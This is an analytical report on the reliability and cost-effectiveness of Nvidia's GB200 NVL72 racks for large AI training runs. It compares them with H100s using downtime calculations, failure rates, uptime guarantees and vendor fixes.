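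Later measurements support the speed-up reading. Nvidia's 2.85 on DeepSeek-V3 in March 2026 is much closer to 2.7 than to 4.3. Nvidia's undated early GB200 result is only 1.65 times the H100 figure from March 2026.

The literal reading could still be right if SemiAnalysis's H100s ran slower software. The PyTorch-based H100 results that Nvidia published for DeepSeek V3 were at least 30% below the Megatron Core result, and the GB200's 1,048 trillion is 4.2 times the better PyTorch-based result. But the 2.7 was more likely a forecast of speed, and if so, it was accurate.

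### How downtime changes the result

An illustrative calculation can show how much downtime matters without the figures in Patel and Nishball's paid analysis. It multiplies the speed-up by the share of GPUs in use and the share of time they are running, then divides by the cost ratio.

Take a speed-up of 2.6. Dividing by 1.6 gives 1.63 times the H100's performance per TCO.

If the operator uses only 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack, performance per TCO falls to 1.44, because the buyer still pays for all 72. Nvidia used 64 per rack in its largest MLPerf 5.0 entry, partly because the model divided neatly over 64 GPUs. Speed per GPU in MLPerf leaves out the eight unused GPUs.

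Finally, if the GB200 loses 10% more of its running time than the H100 does, its performance per TCO falls to 1.30. Four extra stoppages a day would cause that loss if each led to 36 minutes of repairs and repeated work.

With both losses, the GB200 needs to be 2.0 times as fast as the H100 to break even, instead of 1.6. It would deliver only 10% more training per dollar at the speed-up of 2.2 that Nvidia measured on Llama 3.1 405B, but 42% more at the 2.85 on DeepSeek-V3. Software gains therefore greatly increased the extra time the GB200 could lose to breakdowns before its advantage disappeared. With 64 GPUs in use, that limit is 18% at a speed-up of 2.2 and 37% at 2.85.

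The calculation may slightly overstate the downtime, since the eight spare GPUs can prevent some of it by replacing failed ones. It also leaves out the engineers' time.

### Energy per token

The GB200 needs a smaller speed-up to beat the H100 on energy than on cost. Its all-in power is 1.87 kilowatts, against 1.37 for the H100, so it uses less energy per token once it is more than 1.37 times as fast. At the Llama 3.1 405B speed-up of 2.2, it would use about 39% less energy per token than the H100, and at the DeepSeek-V3 speed-up about 52% less. These figures are estimates from typical power use, not measurements of the runs. Nvidia's advertised 25-fold gain in energy efficiency is for serving models to users and has little bearing on training.

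SemiAnalysis says both power figures include a share of cooling. But the H100 figure of 1.37 kilowatts probably leaves out most of the data center's overhead, because it is close to Patel and Nishball's earlier estimate of 1.4 kilowatts before cooling. Their estimate with overhead was 1.8 kilowatts. The break-even ratio stays at 1.37 if overhead adds the same percentage to both systems' power. Liquid cooling usually needs less energy than air cooling, which would lower the ratio for the GB200. Idle GPUs would raise it, to at most 1.54 if eight in each rack did no work but drew full power.

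## Reliability in operation, and what vendors and buyers did

In February 2026, OpenAI released a leading model trained entirely on GB200 NVL72 racks. Less than six months earlier, SemiAnalysis had reported that even the most advanced operators could not yet do very large training runs on them. Cloud providers and suppliers confirm that the early racks had problems. But nobody appears to have published a failure rate for the GB200 NVL72, so it's hard to say how much less reliable it was than the H100.

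Patel and Nishball reported in August 2025 that the copper backplane was still not reliable enough, even after a long burn-in, in which operators run new hardware under heavy load to expose weak parts. Labs were then completing frontier-scale runs only on Nvidia's H100 and H200 and on Google's TPU chips. Operators considered the tools for finding backplane faults poor, and Patel and Nishball wanted Nvidia to improve them and to hold manufacturers to stricter tests before they delivered racks. The two writers still considered the GB200's rollout only slightly slower than those of earlier generations.

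### How one fault stops a job

Most large training runs are synchronous, so every GPU must finish a step before any can start the next. If an NVLink connection fails, the GPU behind it can't deliver its partial results, and the others wait. The job then crashes, or hangs until a timer stops it. The operator replaces the faulty hardware and restarts every GPU from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training state.

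Salpekar, Varma and colleagues measured these restarts at Meta in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026). A restart with about 98,000 GPUs took up to 10 minutes. Reconnecting the GPUs took about 200 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs, and the first training step could take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds. The job also loses any work done since the last checkpoint. Meta saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes, so a full restart would repeat about 17 minutes of work on average.

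All of this applies to H100s too, but a broken H100 server takes only eight GPUs out of service. Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025) report in *ClusterMAX™ 2.0*, the second edition of SemiAnalysis's cloud ratings, that one faulty part in a GB200 NVL72 can force the operator to take all 72 GPUs offline. Cloud providers told them that this, along with repair time, was a bigger problem than the number of failures.

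After replacing a backplane, technicians have to align the connectors of all 27 trays and install matching firmware on the compute trays, switches and network cards. They then check that all 72 GPUs can reach each other and tune the electrical signals on each link. If some links still fail, they reseat or swap parts and may have to start again with another backplane. Once the links work, they can install the operating system, reconnect the rack to the wider network and run stress tests. Providers estimate that the process takes anywhere from nine hours to several days.

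Technicians therefore try hard to avoid replacing the wrong part. If a single link has failed, the fault is probably in one connector pin or one path through the backplane. If all the links on one GPU have failed, the GPU or its wiring is the likely cause. Random failures across the rack suggest a bad backplane. Technicians can also swap two trays and see whether the fault moves with the tray or stays with the slot.

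### Why operators train on 64 of 72 GPUs

The AI lab Reflection describes this practice in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The lab trained its Beam model on 6,144 GPUs in GB300 NVL72 racks, the successors to the GB200 racks. It used 16 of the 18 compute trays in each rack, or 64 GPUs, so the job occupied 96 racks.

The main benefit of using only 16 of a rack's 18 trays is that the rack can stay in the job when a tray fails. If each tray works 99% of the time and trays fail independently, all 18 would work at once only 83% of the time, but at least 16 would work 99.9% of the time. Reflection could also pick the 16 best-performing trays in each rack. Using 16 trays in every rack made scheduling simpler, since Reflection's software allocates machines in powers of two.

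Reflection ran lower-priority jobs on the spare trays until the main job needed them, so counting the eight spare GPUs as idle overstates their cost for an operator with enough small jobs to fill them. Spare trays don't help if the backplane fails, because the whole rack then has to come out.

### Failure rates on H100s and newer systems

Meta's training of Llama 3 405B provides the best-known H100 baseline. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, and faulty GPU memory caused another 72.

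The table compares this run with three later sets of figures, none of which come from GB200 racks. The rates for Meta's later job assume eight GPUs per server. Salpekar and colleagues don't name the GPU model used in that job, but it had HBM3 memory, as the H100 does.

| Operator | Hardware | GPUs | Interruptions or failures | Per 1,000 GPUs per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 405B | H100 | up to 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | 0.47 |
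| Meta, later job | probably H100 | about 32,000 | 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day | 0.29 |
| Lablup and partners | B200, eight-GPU servers | 504 | 17 in 55 days | 0.61 |
| Reflection, Beam | GB300 NVL72 | 6,144 | 103 in 20.2 days | 0.83 |

Per GPU, Reflection's job stopped about 1.8 times as often as the Llama 3 run and nearly three times as often as Meta's later job. But this is weak evidence that racks fail more often than servers. Reflection's count covers every cause, including power failures that disabled the whole cluster and login credentials that expired during the run. Failure rates on H100s also vary a lot. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, or 0.80 per 1,000 GPUs per day, which is almost the same as Reflection's rate.

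The B200 servers use the same chip generation as the GB200 but have no rack backplane. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study by a company that makes software for managing GPU clusters, classifies five of the 17 failures as NVLink errors. In an older ByteDance study of more than 10,000 GPUs, NVLink errors made up only 1.7% of faults. Reflection traced most of its NVLink faults to the switches. Some of the NVLink trouble in Nvidia's newer systems may therefore be unrelated to the copper cables, though 17 failures are too few to show much.

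The Beam run also shows how much training time an operator can lose to interruptions, and how much of that time the operator can recover. After a failure, the job typically took 9.7 minutes to complete its next step, then another 34 minutes to get back to 90% of full speed. In 19 cases, it crashed again before it had fully recovered its speed.

For most of the run, only 73% of the time produced training progress that Reflection kept. The remaining time included 1.7 days when the cluster was doing other work. Reflection then adjusted its alerts and checkpoint schedule and improved its detection of hardware faults, among other changes. The share rose to 92% in the last 3.4 days.

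Meta achieved 95–97% on its 32,000-GPU job. The remaining gap of about 4% is far smaller than the 18% of extra downtime that would cancel the GB200's cost advantage at a speed-up of 2.2. Reflection had better hardware than the first GB200 buyers and could learn from their experience, so this is better evidence of what rack-scale systems could achieve by 2026 than of how the racks performed in August 2025.

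### What suppliers and cloud providers reported

Accounts of connection faults predate SemiAnalysis's comparison. *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating* (Tom's Hardware, May 2025) relayed a Financial Times report in which engineers at Nvidia's suppliers described liquid cooling leaks, overheating, software bugs and connection problems between chips. The suppliers had reportedly solved these problems, and shipments had begun at the end of the first quarter.

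Operators were still complaining in August. A likely reason is that some faults took time to appear. According to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia traced the NVLink problem to a firmware bug that made connections lose synchronization over time. A short factory test could easily miss such a bug.

Every provider using the GB200 NVL72 at scale had told SemiAnalysis about backplane problems, according to the firm's *ClusterMAX 2.0* report of November 2025. The report draws on interviews with more than 140 cloud customers as well as contact with the providers. It isn't independent confirmation of the August comparison, because SemiAnalysis published both and Nishball worked on both.

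The problems were worst at Google and Amazon, which had chosen the version that splits the 72 GPUs between two racks. Meta used a similar design, with 168 copper cables linking each pair of racks. These cables are longer than the connections inside a single rack, so their signals are harder to keep clean. The two-rack version is easier to cool, but the cables add another source of NVLink faults. Some of the complaints about the GB200 may reflect the two-rack design more than the single-rack backplane that Patel and Nishball criticized.

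### Uptime guarantees

Because one fault can idle a whole rack, customers and cloud providers had to renegotiate the service-level agreement (SLA), which sets the uptime that a provider promises by contract. Nanos and colleagues found three main arrangements:

| Provider's promise | Trays the customer can use |
|---|---|
| Each tray works 99% of the time, and at least 16 of 18 work 95% of the time | 18 |
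| Each tray works 99% of the time | 16, with the provider keeping two for spares or other work |
| All 18 trays work 95% of the time | 18 |

The first arrangement suggests that providers were worried about faults in shared parts. If trays failed only independently, 99% uptime for each would keep at least 16 working 99.9% of the time. The provider promised just 95%, which leaves a lot of room for failures of the backplane or switches. (Providers also have an obvious reason to promise less than they expect to deliver.)

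CoreWeave and Oracle offered more, guaranteeing 99% uptime for whole racks, with penalties for missing it. A 99% guarantee allows about seven hours of downtime a month, compared with about 36 at 95%. Replacing a backplane takes at least nine hours, so a single replacement would breach a 99% guarantee for that rack unless the provider could quickly supply another rack. Some providers compensated customers by deducting downtime from the current bill, and others gave credit toward future spending.

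CoreWeave went further in *Building for What's Next* (2025), claiming "consistent 99% rack-level uptime". It credits software that manages each rack as a single unit, isolates faulty parts and brings healthy machines into service. It also says it now resolves in minutes outages that used to last several days. That is plausible if CoreWeave means switching customers to spare hardware, but not if it means repairing a backplane.

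The post gives no measurements and doesn't define uptime. CoreWeave wrote it to celebrate its top rating in *ClusterMAX 2.0*. The penalties in CoreWeave's contracts are a better reason to believe the figure, since the company would lose money by missing it often.

Even 99% uptime per rack isn't enough for a large job without spare racks. If each of the 96 racks in Reflection's run worked 99% of the time and failed independently, all 96 would work at once only 38% of the time. Uptime is also a poor measure of how often jobs stop. A link that fails for a few seconds can crash a training run while barely affecting the month's uptime.

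### What Nvidia changed

Nvidia does not appear to have replied publicly to the August comparison. It continued to work on the problems, which it would have had to do even if the comparison had not been published.

Nvidia's most important fix was probably firmware version 1.3, which it released in November 2025 to stop NVLink connections losing synchronization. Nanos and colleagues put the release six to seven months after the first two-rack systems shipped. Nvidia blamed the firmware rather than the hardware, but Nanos and colleagues believed significant hardware faults remained, and operators were still complaining about the backplane and cables.

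Progress on diagnostic tools was slower. In November, Nanos and colleagues described Nvidia's approach as "whack-a-mole", with new tools appearing as each kind of fault came up. Providers that could quickly build these tools into their own systems had an advantage. Nvidia offers NVSentinel, a tool for removing faulty machines from service and repairing them, but Reflection built its own system.

Nvidia also fixed a bug in NCCL, the library that GPUs use to exchange data. Before version 2.28, a failed network card could make a job hang without an error message. Reflection ran into this bug and needed a workaround until the new version was ready.

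Nvidia's hardware changes were more conservative. It had planned a new board for the GB300 that would have let operators replace individual GPUs, but two suppliers had trouble installing it. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia returned to the GB200's board and postponed the new one until its Rubin generation. That reduced the risk of another difficult production launch but made repairs harder than they would have been with the new board. Nvidia has also kept the basic rack design. SemiAnalysis still lists an NVLink backplane and cabling among the parts of the Vera Rubin NVL72, the GB300 rack's successor.

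### The first frontier models trained on GB200

Many customers still hesitated to move to Blackwell in November 2025, when Nanos and colleagues based their ratings mainly on H100 and H200 clusters. The largest buyers kept ordering. Microsoft built a GB300 cluster for OpenAI and, according to Nvidia, aims to install hundreds of thousands of GB300 GPUs. OpenAI has committed to more than 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. These orders show confidence in Nvidia but aren't strong evidence that the racks had become reliable for training, because the buyers also need the racks to serve models to users.

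OpenAI's training runs are better evidence. Nvidia says that OpenAI trained GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, on both Hopper and GB200 systems. In a statement quoted by Wccftech, OpenAI names the H100, H200 and GB200 NVL72 only as part of its training infrastructure and doesn't say how much of GPT-5.2's training ran on each.

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, followed in February 2026. Nvidia says OpenAI trained it entirely on GB200 NVL72 racks, and Neowin's *OpenAI debuts GPT-5.3-Codex* reports a similar statement from OpenAI. Neither statement gives the number of GPUs or makes clear whether OpenAI trained the model from scratch. Building on an earlier model would have required a much smaller run.

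By April 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, Nvidia had reported that the two companies had brought up the first GB200 cluster with 100,000 GPUs, and that the cluster had completed several large training runs. Nvidia also claimed a new standard for reliability at this scale, but gave no failure rate or uptime.

GPT-6 Astra followed in September. Nvidia's Jensen Huang wrote that OpenAI had trained it on more than 100,000 "Grace Blackwell" GPUs (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*, 2026). That name covers both the GB200 and GB300. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs (PC Gamer, *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*). PC Gamer mistakenly describes these as 100,000 server racks, which would hold 7.2 million GPUs. OpenAI probably used around 1,400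 to 1,600 racks, depending on how many GPUs it used in each.

SemiAnalysis's forecast of significant efficiency gains by the end of 2025 was about right. In the MLPerf results of November 2025, Nvidia reported that the GB200 trained the largest model three times as fast as Hopper, up from 2.2 times in June, with nearly twice the performance per dollar. Lower-precision arithmetic may account for part of the gain. OpenAI released the first leading model trained entirely on GB200 about a month into 2026, so it was probably already training the model, or preparing to, by the end of 2025.

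OpenAI has not published failure rates for these runs. If its GPUs failed as often as Reflection's, a job on 100,000 of them would stop about every 17 minutes. With 10-minute restarts, it would spend more than half its time recovering. OpenAI must have had far fewer failures or recovered from them faster.

Meta has developed one such method. Salpekar and colleagues divided 98,000 H100s into 12 groups, each training its own copy of the model. When a GPU failed, only its group had to restart, and the other 11 soon resumed training. This reduced the time the whole job was stopped after each failure from 10 minutes to 3. They estimate that, with one failure every 18 minutes, the method would raise the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%.
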